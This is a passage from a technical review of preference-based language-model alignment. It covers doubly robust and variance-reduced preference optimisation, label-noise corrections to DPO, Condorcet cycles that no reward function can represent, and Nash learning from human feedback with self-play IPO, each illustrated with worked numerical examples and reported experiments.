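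The proof also requires overlap, meaning that the experiment could have shown any text the language model might write. No finite collection of texts strictly satisfies this. Lin and colleagues estimated the experiment's probability of showing each text with a language model fine-tuned on the experiment's texts. This gives new texts some probability, but the probabilities are no longer known exactly.

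The researchers tested both methods on Llama 2 7B, with GPT-4 judging the outputs. On comments labelled for hate speech, the doubly robust version beat a method that relied on the outcome model alone. On texts about the Hong Kong protests, which readers scored by how strongly they thought the United States should support Hong Kong, the basic method beat the doubly robust one. The outcome model there was a linear regression on word categories, and the researchers suspect it mostly added noise.

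In a harsher test, they reversed the sign of every score in the outcome model's training data. The method that relied on that model became significantly worse, but the doubly robust version did not. However, the Hong Kong judgements were hard even for people. Agreement between human annotators was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Three estimators of total preference

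Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) extend the technique to comparisons in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. They estimate the total preference for a policy π over the reference policy π_ref, which is the probability that annotators prefer a response from π to one from π_ref.

In each comparison, the reference policy generates two responses, Y1 and Y2, and Z is 1 if Y1 wins and 0 if Y2 wins. Let g(y, y') be the preference model's estimate of the probability that y beats y', and let w(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) be the importance weight. The three estimators average these quantities over the dataset:

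- Direct: ½[g(π, Y1) + g(π, Y2)], where g(π, y') is the average of g(y, y') over responses y drawn from π.
- Importance-weighted: ½[w(Y1)Z + w(Y2)(1 − Z)], which is half the weight of the winning response.
- Doubly robust: the direct quantity plus ½[w(Y1) − w(Y2)]·[Z − g(Y1, Y2)].

The direct estimator needs a correct preference model, and the importance-weighted estimator needs correct reference probabilities. The doubly robust estimator needs only one of the two to be correct.

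In a simple example, a prompt has two responses, a and b, which the reference policy makes equally likely. Annotators prefer a to b with probability 0.8, and π gives the two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If a response compared with itself counts as half a win, a beats a response drawn from the reference policy with probability 0.65, and b does so with probability 0.35. The total preference is therefore 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.62.

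Now suppose the preference model predicts that a beats b with probability 0.6. The direct estimate falls to 0.54. The importance weights are 1.8 for a and 0.2 for b, and half of the comparisons are between a and b. In those comparisons, a's win rate is 0.2 higher than predicted, so the correction is ½ × ½ × (1.8 − 0.2) × 0.2 = 0.08, which brings the estimate back to 0.62.

If the developer also mistakes the reference probabilities for 0.6 and 0.4, the weights become 1.5 and 0.25. The correction is then 0.0625, and the estimate is about 0.603. With unlimited data, the estimators give these results:

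| Estimator | Both right | Preference model wrong | Reference wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Importance-weighted | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Doubly robust | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.603 |

The doubly robust estimator doesn't always do as well as it does in the last column, because double robustness guarantees nothing when both models are badly wrong. If the developer took the reference probabilities to be 0.2 and 0.8, the correction would be 0.219 and the estimate 0.759, which is further from the truth than the direct estimate.

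Doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO) chooses the policy that maximises the doubly robust estimate minus a KL penalty of strength β. If both models are correct and data is unlimited, DRPO has the same target as IPO, not RLHF.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let e_g be the root-mean-square error of the preference model, and e_ref that of the ratio of estimated to true reference probabilities. Xu and colleagues prove that the doubly robust estimate's mean squared error is the sum of three parts:

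- the efficiency bound, the lowest error that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples, which is of order 1/n for n comparisons,
- extra variance of order (e_g + e_ref)/n, and
- squared bias of order (e_g · e_ref)².

The estimate is consistent if either error is zero. It reaches the efficiency bound if both errors shrink to zero and their product shrinks faster than 1/√n. For example, each error can shrink as n^(−0.3), which would be too slow if the estimate relied on one model alone. The proof assumes that the importance weights stay below a fixed limit and that the developer fits both models on data separate from the evaluation data. A developer with a single dataset can split it, fit the models on one part, evaluate on the other, and then swap the parts.

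The doubly robust estimator can be much more efficient than the importance-weighted one. When both models are right in the two-response example, its variance per comparison is 0.062 rather than 0.146, so it needs fewer than half as many comparisons for the same precision. The efficiency bound treats the reference policy as unknown, but a developer who knows it can lower the variance to 0.051 by averaging the direct term over the reference policy instead of over the observed responses.

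For the trained policy, Xu and colleagues bound the shortfall in total preference, relative to the best policy in the class, by a quantity of order

β + √(v/n) + v/n + e_g · e_ref,

where v measures the complexity of the policy class. This holds without Bradley-Terry. Consistency requires β to shrink to zero as the data grow, because the KL penalty itself holds the policy back from the highest total preference. A fixed penalty would also keep pulling the policy towards the estimated reference, even if that estimate were wrong.

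They then compare methods when Bradley-Terry does hold, rewards are bounded and the policy class contains the best policy. Writing e_r for the error in the reward model and assuming a well-chosen β, the bounds on the suboptimality gap in expected reward are of these orders, ignoring logarithms:

| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Two-stage RLHF with PPO | √(v/n) + e_r |
| DPO | √(v/n) + e_ref |
| DRPO | √(v/n) + e_r · e_ref |

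DPO's bound also assumes that every response has a reference probability above some fixed constant and that the best response beats the second best by a fixed margin. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that a method performs better, although Xu and colleagues argue that in some settings the errors actually do affect PPO and DPO without being reduced.

The bigger difficulty is the constants. In the last term of the DRPO proof, the product of the errors is multiplied by the largest importance weight. If that weight is 1,000, far below the ratios in the training runs mentioned earlier, and both errors are 0.1, the term is 10, while total preference can't exceed 1.

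### Long responses and clipped weights

The weight for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio is normally distributed under the reference policy, with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the other tokens. Over 200 tokens, the KL divergence is only 4 and the weight still averages 1, but the weight's variance is e^8 − 1, or about 2,980. Most weights are close to zero and a few are very large. The usual formula for effective sample size divides n by one plus this variance, so 10,000 weighted comparisons are equivalent to between three and four equally weighted ones.

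Xu and colleagues therefore clip the weights to between 0.04 and 2.5 during training. This limits the variance but introduces bias. In the 200-token example, the clipped weights would average about 0.26, while the true weights average 1.

Clipping has the same effect as a deliberate error in the reference policy, so it causes no bias when the preference model is right but leaves much of the model's bias in place when the model is wrong. In the two-response example, clipping weights to between 0.8 and 1.2 would shrink the correction from 0.08 to 0.02 and leave the estimate at 0.56. Tighter clipping brings DRPO closer to optimising against the preference model alone. Like two-stage RLHF, DRPO also requires fresh responses from the policy throughout training, which it needs for the direct term.

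### Tests of DRPO

Xu and colleagues first tested the estimator on film reviews from IMDb, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences. Random numbers served as the wrong preference model, and a language model without fine-tuning served as the wrong reference policy. Using Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model, they measured these mean squared errors:

| | 500 comparisons | 2,000 | 3,000 |
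|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.0022 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| Preference model wrong | 0.0249 | 0.0168 | 0.0166 |
| Reference wrong | 0.0669 | 0.0134 | 0.0084 |
| Both wrong | 0.2652 | 0.0433 | 0.0460 |

Having one correct model clearly helps. But with the wrong preference model, the error levels off at about 0.017, a typical miss of 0.13, although the theorem implies that it should keep falling towards zero. Clipping may be the reason, since the researchers capped the weights at 100 in this test, and with a random preference model the estimate's accuracy depends entirely on the correction.

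They then trained policies on two datasets, with GPT-4o as the judge. For summaries of Reddit posts, they started from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model whose fine-tuning had used a filtered part of the data, so it was a poor match for the policy behind the comparisons. DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat PPO and DPO, and had these win rates against variants of DPO:

| Opponent | DRPO's win rate |
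|---|---|
| IPO | 98.5% |
| Contrastive preference optimisation | 90.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% |
| RSO | 69.5% |
| rDPO | 65.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% |
| ORPO | 57.5% |

Dr. DPO, rDPO and cDPO are designed for flipped labels, and RSO draws its training pairs by rejection sampling.

On HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the same version of DRPO beat PPO 57% of the time and roughly tied with DPO. A version with a more general preference model that doesn't assume Bradley-Terry did best. On instructions from outside the dataset, DRPO did about as well as the variants designed for flipped labels.

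DRPO's win rate over IPO is hard to attribute to double robustness. DRPO and IPO maximise the same objective when their inputs are right, and a reference policy poor enough to ruin IPO would presumably have hurt DPO and its other variants just as badly. Xu and colleagues tuned PPO but mostly kept DPO and its variants at their software's defaults, and a default β that suits DPO can be far from the best one for IPO. The comparisons with PPO are more informative because PPO and the Bradley-Terry version of DRPO used the same reward model, so the difference between them comes from the correction and from how DRPO uses the scores.

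### Less variance around the same wrong model

DRPO changes what the developer maximises. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, instead keep the usual reward model or DPO policy and make its estimate less variable. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), assumes that the reward model is too simple and that the developer knows the reference policy. It first fits a more flexible auxiliary preference model, then trains the simple model on a loss with three terms:

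1. the ordinary loss on the observed labels,
2. minus the loss that the auxiliary model would predict on average for the same pairs, and
3. plus the loss that it would predict for fresh pairs from the reference policy.

The second and third terms have the same expected value if the reference policy is right, so the estimand doesn't change. They reduce variance because a wrong model's best fit depends on which pairs are in the sample. In the first section's example of preferences that no rewards can reproduce, a model fitted to equal numbers of each pair puts A above B by 0.46. If a sample of 300 happened to contain 84 comparisons of A with C instead of 100, the fitted difference would be 0.51, even with every observed win rate exactly right. The fresh pairs in VRPO's loss offset this chance imbalance.

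The fitted difference still converges to 0.46, while the true log-odds are 1. VRPO therefore doesn't remove the bias from misspecification. Its target depends on the mix of pairs, so it has the same projection problem as DPO.

Ye and colleagues prove that VRPO has lower variance in large samples and that this lowers the suboptimality gap. The gain disappears when the simple model is correctly specified, because the best fit is then the same for every mix of pairs. Error in the auxiliary model adds a term of the same order as the gain, 1/n, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the auxiliary model becomes accurate as the data grow.

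VRPO's responses beat DPO's 78% to 81% of the time on HH across five sampling temperatures. The test used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. VRPO used a hinge loss here instead of the logistic one to keep training stable. The researchers also trained DPO with the hinge loss to check that it didn't explain VRPO's advantage, and DPO did worse. VRPO's gains on Reddit summaries were modest.

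An 80% win rate seems large for a method that only reduces variance. In the team's IMDb experiment, VRPO also beat DPO when the simple model was correctly specified, a case where their theory predicts no difference. They attribute this to DPO's poor fit to the true preferences. VRPO may instead benefit from training on fresh responses labelled by a better preference model, much as online methods do.

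### Labels flipped at random

The methods so far assume that labels reflect what annotators prefer. Now suppose each label is wrong with a known probability ε < 1/2, regardless of the prompt or responses. For instance, an annotator might click the wrong button.

Write ℓ(h) = −log σ(βh) for DPO's loss on a comparison, where h is the difference in log-ratios between the recorded winner and loser. If the label is wrong, the correct loss is ℓ(−h). The aim is to find a combination aℓ(h) + bℓ(−h) whose average over random flips equals the loss for the true label. With h measured in favour of the true winner, this requires

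(1 − ε)[aℓ(h) + bℓ(−h)] + ε[aℓ(−h) + bℓ(h)] = ℓ(h).

Matching the coefficients of ℓ(h) and ℓ(−h) gives (1 − ε)a + εb = 1 and εa + (1 − ε)b = 0. Solving for a and b gives the unbiased loss,

[(1 − ε)ℓ(h) − εℓ(−h)]/(1 − 2ε),

which rDPO minimises. The same formula corrects a reward model in two-stage RLHF, with the reward difference in place of βh.

If annotators truly prefer one response with probability 0.8 and ε = 0.1, it wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. DPO fits 0.74. The corrected loss fits (0.74 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) = 0.8. Dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies sampling error along with the signal:

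| ε | Recorded win rate | DPO's implicit reward difference | Standard error of corrected win rate, 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.078 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.121 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.248 |

The error grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε), so the number of comparisons needed for a given precision grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)². At ε = 0.4, this is about 25 times as many as at ε = 0.

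A worse problem is that, with one label per pair, the corrected loss has no lower bound. Since ℓ(−h) − ℓ(h) = βh, it equals ℓ(h) − εβh/(1 − 2ε), which keeps falling as h grows. DPO also increases h on pairs whose labels all agree, but its loss can't go below zero and its gradient fades. The gradient of the corrected loss with respect to h never falls below εβ/(1 − 2ε) in magnitude. The corrected loss is unbiased for any fixed policy, but a flexible policy can drive it to minus infinity on the training data.

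A more cautious variant, cDPO, minimises (1 − ε)ℓ(h) + εℓ(−h). It treats every label as if it were right with probability 1 − ε, so a single label gives a finite target, βh = log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 at ε = 0.1. However, this biases the fit in the other direction. In the example, cDPO fits 0.69, below both the true 0.8 and the recorded 0.74.

Label flips at a constant rate ε matter much less for IPO and DRPO. They multiply every average win rate's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, which has the same effect as dividing β by 1 − 2ε. Tuning β therefore already corrects for them, except for the loss of precision. Xu and colleagues suggest that DRPO would do better on HH with a preference model that allows for noise. With plenty of data, such a model should help only if the flip rate varies between comparisons.

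### When the noise rate is wrong

If the developer assumes a noise rate of ε' when the true rate is ε, the fitted probability's distance from one half is (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε') times what it should be. In the example, where ε = 0.1, assuming 0.2 gives a fitted probability of 0.9 instead of 0.8. Assuming 0.3 would require a probability of 1.1, which is impossible, so the loss has no minimum even with unlimited data. Assuming too little noise is safer because the worst case, ε' = 0, is ordinary DPO.

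The labels alone rarely reveal ε. A recorded win rate of 74% fits a true preference of 0.8 with 10% of labels flipped just as well as a true preference of 0.74 with none flipped. The 72.6% agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers could mean that they gave the wrong label 16% of the time on questions with a clear answer, or that they made no mistakes and their preferences were divided. In the second case, "correcting" the minority's labels would exaggerate the majority's view. To tell the two apart, a developer needs further evidence, such as comparisons with a known answer or the same annotator's later judgement on the same pair.

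### Guarding against the worst case

Distributionally robust DPO minimises the largest expected loss over a set of distributions that might have produced the data. The developer specifies this set but doesn't need to know the noise rate. Liu and colleagues describe recent variants that optimise against worst-case perturbations of the preferences.

Suppose the set allows each preference probability to differ from the recorded one by up to 0.1. For a pair with a recorded win rate of 0.74, the worst case for any policy that favours the winner is 0.64, which is therefore the robust fit. The noise correction moved the same pair up to 0.8, because it uses knowledge of how the labels went wrong to reverse the errors. The robust method guards against every error up to a given size, so it moves the estimate toward 0.5 instead. If the recorded rate is between 0.4 and 0.6, the robust policy leaves the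 ratio of the two responses' probabilities at its reference value.

The set can also cover changes in how often each comparison occurs, for example because users ask different questions from those in the dataset. If the set contains every distribution within a given KL divergence of the data, the worst-case distribution weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/λ), where λ is smaller for larger sets. Training therefore gives more weight to the comparisons the policy fits worst, which helps if they represent a neglected kind of prompt.

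Weighting comparisons by exp(loss/λ) backfires if the high-loss ones are mislabelled. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped and the policy has reached a margin of βh = 2 in favour of the true winner on every pair. The loss is 0.13 on a correct label and 2.13 on a flipped one. With λ = 1, each flipped label gets 7.4 times the weight of a correct one, and flipped labels together get 45% of the total weight. Weights that fall as the loss rises, such as exp(−loss/λ), reduce the influence of flipped labels, but they also discount rare comparisons that the policy has yet to learn.

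## Preferences that no reward function can represent

No reward function can represent certain preferences, even with perfect labels and unlimited data. The simplest case is a Condorcet cycle, in which a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Whichever response gets the highest reward, a majority prefers one of the others.

### How consistent people produce a cycle

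Nobody in the group has to be inconsistent. Suppose ten annotators rank three responses from best to worst:

| Number of annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |
| 1 | A, C, B |

Seven of the ten annotators prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A. A ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences, so if every annotator is consistent, the three shares can't add up to more than 2. Here they add up to 1.9. If each share were 0.7, they would add up to 2.1, and some annotators would have to contradict themselves.

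With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit gives rewards of 0.13 to A, 0 to C and −0.13 to B. A ranks first because it wins 55% of its comparisons, against 50% for C and 45% for B. This ranking contradicts two of the three majority preferences by putting A above C and C above B, whereas the order A, B, C would contradict only one. Two-stage RLHF with a small β then produces A almost every time, even though 60% of annotators prefer C to A.

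DPO has the same optimum. IPO doesn't assume Bradley-Terry, but it also favours A when the reference policy is uniform and all pairs are equally common, because it scores each response by its average win rate against responses from a fixed policy. The ranking also depends on how often developers compare each pair. If they compare C with A more than 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, the Bradley-Terry fit puts C first.

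### Wrong order and wrong probabilities

A reward function can fail in a milder way. In the first section's example of misspecification, A beat B and B beat C with probability 0.731 each, and A beat C with probability 0.6. No rewards reproduce these probabilities under Bradley-Terry, but any rewards that rank A above B and B above C match the majority preference in every pair.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*) examines whether a reward function can capture the order of a group's preferences, without matching the exact probabilities. Under the paper's definition, a reward function does this if it always gives the higher reward to the response that the majority prefers. The paper proves that, if there are no ties, such a function exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle.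 Without a cycle, the majority votes put all the responses in a single order, so any rewards that decrease along that order will work.

Checking triples is enough to detect any cycle, because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

Reward modelling can fail to find a suitable reward function even when one exists. In an example from the same paper, two of five annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other three C, A, B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to every alternative. There is no cycle, and rewards of 3 for C, 2 for A and 1 for B would capture the majority preferences. But all five annotators prefer A to B, which gives A the highest average win rate,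 and the Bradley-Terry fit puts A above C by about 0.3. This failure comes from the formula that links rewards to probabilities, and a different way of fitting rewards could avoid it, but no fitting method can make a reward function represent a cycle.

### Cycles in a random model

How often should cycles occur? Liu, Long and colleagues study m annotators who each rank the same K responses at random. Every response has a positive weight. An annotator picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, picks the second from the remaining responses in the same way, and continues to the end. If m is at least 3 and all the weights lie between fixed limits, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

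1 − c₁e^(−c₂K),

where the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on the limits. With three annotators and three equally weighted responses, the probability is only 12/216, or 5.6%. But the number of triples grows as the cube of K, and the theorem shows that a cycle soon becomes nearly certain. They conclude that reward-based methods cannot fully capture human preferences.

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because the random model is itself a Bradley-Terry model. They show that an annotator's ranking has the same distribution as the finishing order in a race where each response's time is exponentially distributed, with a rate equal to its weight. One response therefore beats another with probability equal to its own weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the reward, so a reward function perfectly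 represents preferences in the population that supplies the annotators.

The cycles appear because a small panel can vote differently from the population. If one response has twice the weight of another, a panel of three picks the wrong one 26% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so less than 0.1% of the time. When all weights are equal, the population is indifferent and any majority is due to chance, however large the panel. The theorem also bounds the weights, so no response can be overwhelmingly worse than another. Most strings that a language model could produce are far worse than a sensible answer, so the relevant K is the number of good answers of similar quality. The theorem shows that no reward function is likely to match a small panel's votes on many nearly equal responses, but not that whole populations have cyclic preferences.

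### Measured rates

The best measurements of non-transitive preferences come from AI judges, which developers often use in place of annotators. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare three models' answers at a time to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results, because AI judges tend to favour one position. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were closely matched. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was 20.9% to 22.9%. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo probably produced cycles because it could not tell the answers apart.

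Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions removed the cycles. Among the 20 models compared, there was no case in which one model beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first.

Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, found a higher rate of cycles in a harder setting. They took the scores that ten AI judges had given to answers from 63 systems, and put the systems into groups of seven with similar ability. For each judge and group, they held votes in which each of five questions counted as one voter. Of the 3,600 votes, 1,249 (34.7%) contained a majority cycle. A judge's scores put the seven systems in a consistent order on each question, so the cycles come entirely from combining five orders, as in the example of the ten annotators. The rate is high partly because seven systems form 35 triples, any of which can be cyclic, and because five questions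 leave plenty of room for chance.

A third study looked for inconsistency that chance can't explain. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between two items from sets of 50, such as jokes, or people whom a runaway car might hit. If a model has a single ranking plus independent noise, and usually picks A over B and B over C, then it should pick A over C at least as often as either of those. The models broke this rule by more than noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and task. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

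A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than one ranking, which suggests that a single model can behave like a divided group. However, the test doesn't measure how common cycles are, because preferences can fail it without containing a cycle, as the earlier example with probabilities of 0.731, 0.731 and 0.6 would.

None of these studies counts cycles in people's judgements of model answers. Ye, Xiong and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people's choices can be intransitive, and suggest that the roughly 70% accuracy of Bradley-Terry reward models may be another sign of this. The accuracy figure is weak evidence, because InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, and disagreement alone would limit any model to about that accuracy.

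### Modelling preferences without rewards

A general preference model compares two responses directly, rather than scoring each one separately, and estimates the probability that annotators prefer one to the other. Ye and colleagues build one by fine-tuning a language model to read a prompt and two responses, labelled A and B, and answer with the letter of the better one. The probability that the model gives to the letter A is the estimated probability that annotators prefer response A. They randomly swap the responses in the training data so that the model doesn't learn to favour a position.

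They compared this with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained from the same checkpoint on the same data, and measured how often each picked the better response on RewardBench:

| Starting model | Type | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Bradley-Terry | 95.0 | 40.8 | 81.2 | 74.2 |
| Gemma 2B | Preference model | 96.0 | 40.5 | 82.8 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Bradley-Terry | 99.4 | 65.0 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
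| Llama 3 8B | Preference model | 98.9 | 65.2 | 89.5 | 94.8 |

The preference model gained about seven points on reasoning and little elsewhere. This gain may have nothing to do with cyclic preferences, because a model that reads two solutions side by side can look for the step where they diverge, which a reward model scoring each solution separately can't do.

A more compact design gives each response two numbers, u and v, instead of one reward. The log-odds that response i beats response j are u_i v_j − v_i u_j. Setting v to 1 for every response gives the Bradley-Terry model, and letting v vary allows cycles. With three responses, the formula can reproduce any set of pairwise preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Liu, Chen and Yan fitted this form to their AI judges' votes, and it captured 89% of the squared log-odds. Only 103 of the 1,249 cyclic votes were still cyclic after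 the fit, so most of the cycles depended on the other 11%, much of which may be noise.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests a general preference model on artificially constructed cycles. It builds each cycle from three responses rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, changing which quality decides the preference from one pair to the next. These data can be used to test whether a model can represent a cycle, but not to estimate how often annotators produce one.

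### Alignment as a game

A preference model by itself doesn't identify a best response, since in a cycle every response loses to another. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, replaces the search for a best response with a game between two policies. Each policy answers the same prompt, and each tries to make annotators prefer its answer. The developer looks for the policy π that solves

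max over π, min over π′, of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′), the total preference, is the probability that annotators prefer a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′, averaged over prompts. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by switching. Because the two players face the same choices, both can use the same policy and win half the time.

In the ten-annotator example, the equilibrium plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Against this mixture, A wins with probability

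0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5,

and the same sum for B and for C also gives 0.5. No response, and therefore no policy, beats the mixture more than half the time. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the most because the vote between A and B is the most lopsided.

When does the equilibrium mix responses? Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties, it plays a single response exactly when a Condorcet winner exists, and that this response is the winner. A cycle is not enough to cause mixing, because one response may beat all the members of the cycle. Combining this with their other results gives four cases, with β close to zero for both methods:

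| Preferences | Two-stage RLHF | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry holds | Condorcet winner | Condorcet winner |
| Bradley-Terry fails, but there is no cycle | One response, possibly the wrong one | Condorcet winner |
| A cycle, and a Condorcet winner | One response, possibly the wrong one | Condorcet winner |
| A cycle, and no Condorcet winner | One response | A mixture of at least three |

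In their random model, a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of responses, K, grows. Up to logarithmic factors, the probability shrinks as 1/√K with three annotators and as 1/K with any even number. They infer that NLHF will usually produce varied answers, whereas RLHF collapses to one. This inference has the same weakness as the one about cycles, because the population the annotators are drawn from does have a winner unless its favourites are exactly tied.

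The collapse of RLHF also depends on letting β go to zero. In the ten-annotator example with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, two-stage RLHF still assigns probabilities of 0.75, 0.05 and 0.20 to A, B and C, respectively.

### Self-play IPO step by step

Practical versions of the game charge both players a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Each player's best policy then has the familiar exponential form, with its win rate against the opponent as the reward, so the equilibrium satisfies

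π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(p(y ≻ π)/β).

This is IPO's solution, except that the opponent is the trained policy instead of the fixed distribution μ. A developer can therefore approach the equilibrium by running IPO on pairs drawn from the current policy, which is known as self-play IPO.

Ye and colleagues build their algorithm around it. Each round has four steps.

1. Fit a preference model to all the comparisons gathered so far.
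2. Reset the policy to π_ref and train it by self-play. The policy writes two responses to a prompt, the preference model picks a winner, and the policy takes a gradient step on the IPO loss, (h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β))². The gradient treats the two responses as fixed data. The updated policy writes the next pair.
3. Build a second policy that makes the new comparisons more informative. It draws four responses from the trained policy, runs a knock-out tournament among them and returns the winner.
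4. Collect labels on pairs with one response from each policy, and add them to the dataset.

The annotator example shows why the opponent must be updated as the policy changes. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, training to the optimum against the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.23 and 0.32. Training against that new policy gives 0.39, 0.19 and 0.42, because C does well against A, the response the new policy samples most often. Repeating this converges to 0.37, 0.24 and 0.39, the equilibrium at this penalty.

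With β = 0.01, the same procedure never converges. The policy switches from almost always playing A to almost always playing C, then B, then A again, and each new policy beats the previous one. Self-play IPO avoids these jumps by taking small steps and updating the opponent after each one.

### Sample guarantees

Ye and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of comparisons needed to get close to the equilibrium. The gap is how much worse the learned policy does against its strongest opponent than the equilibrium policy does against its own, including the KL penalties. If β is small and the gap is ε, no opponent beats the learned policy more than about 0.5 + ε of the time.

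For a fixed dataset of n comparisons, they use a pessimistic method. It keeps every candidate preference model that nearly agrees with the maximum-likelihood one on the data, then chooses the policy that does best under the worst combination of model and opponent. With M candidates, one of them correct, the gap is with probability 1 − δ at most

4 √(2C log(M/δ)/n).

The coverage coefficient C is large if two models can make similar predictions on the data but different predictions about how the equilibrium policy fares against some opponent. The data must therefore cover the equilibrium policy paired with every possible opponent, which is a stronger requirement than the single-policy coverage discussed earlier.

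When the developer can collect new labels, the eluder coefficient replaces C. The number of rounds T must be at least twice this coefficient, and each round needs 18T log(2TM/δ)/ε² comparisons. One of the T policies then has a gap of at most ε, and the developer finds it with validation data. If T = 10, M is a million, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, each round needs about 357,000 comparisons, or 3.6 million in all, to ensure that no opponent wins more than about 60% of the time. The theorem shows that learning is possible without a reward function, but its constants are too large to be useful for planning a labelling budget.

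### Experiments and computing cost

Ye and colleagues tested the algorithm for three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral. A preference model based on Llama 3 8B supplied the preference labels in place of annotators. The same preference model judged the comparisons with offline IPO below, while GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval 2, which compares each model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Model | Win rate against offline IPO | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
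|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.1% | 4.6% |
| Offline DPO | 41% | 9.3% |
| Offline IPO | 50% | 9.4% |
| Three rounds with self-play IPO | 78% | 17.7% |

The gain is large, but the experiment can't show that the game caused it, because only the winning method trained on its own fresh responses and received new labels between rounds. Iterative DPO benefits from both without any game. A fair test would give iterative DPO the same labels and add a PPO arm to compare NLHF with two-stage RLHF. The implementation also averaged each response's log-probability over its tokens, because IPO failed to converge properly with full log-probabilities. The proof that the loss leads to the equilibrium doesn't cover that version.

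Self-play requires far more computation than DPO, because the policy generates two responses for every training pair and the preference model processes both. In that respect it resembles PPO. Self-play keeps three models in memory (the policy, the reference and the preference model), one fewer than standard RLHF.

Preference models need a lot of computation to compare many responses. A reward model can rank 64 responses with 64 scores, while a preference model needs 2,016 comparisons to cover every pair. A knock-out tournament needs only 63 comparisons, but when preferences form a cycle, the winner depends on which responses meet first. In the ten-annotator example, C wins the tournament if A and B meet first, but A wins if B and C meet first.

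### What the game cannot guarantee

The game doesn't have to use preference probabilities as its payoff. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace each probability p with Ψ(p), as ΨPO does, and ask which functions Ψ lead to sensible equilibria. They require the policy to stay within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside it. If Ψ is continuous at one half and there are no ties, this holds exactly when

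- Ψ(p) + Ψ(1 − p) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every p, and
- Ψ(p) < Ψ(1/2) whenever p is below one half.

Log-odds satisfy both conditions, so a game version of RLHF's objective would handle cycles. In the annotator example, this game gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.245, 0.245 and 0.511, close to the original equilibrium. A payoff that counts only which response wins each vote also works, although it isn't continuous, and it gives each response a probability of one third. The choice of payoff therefore changes how often the policy gives each response, and the Smith condition alone can't determine which mixture is right.

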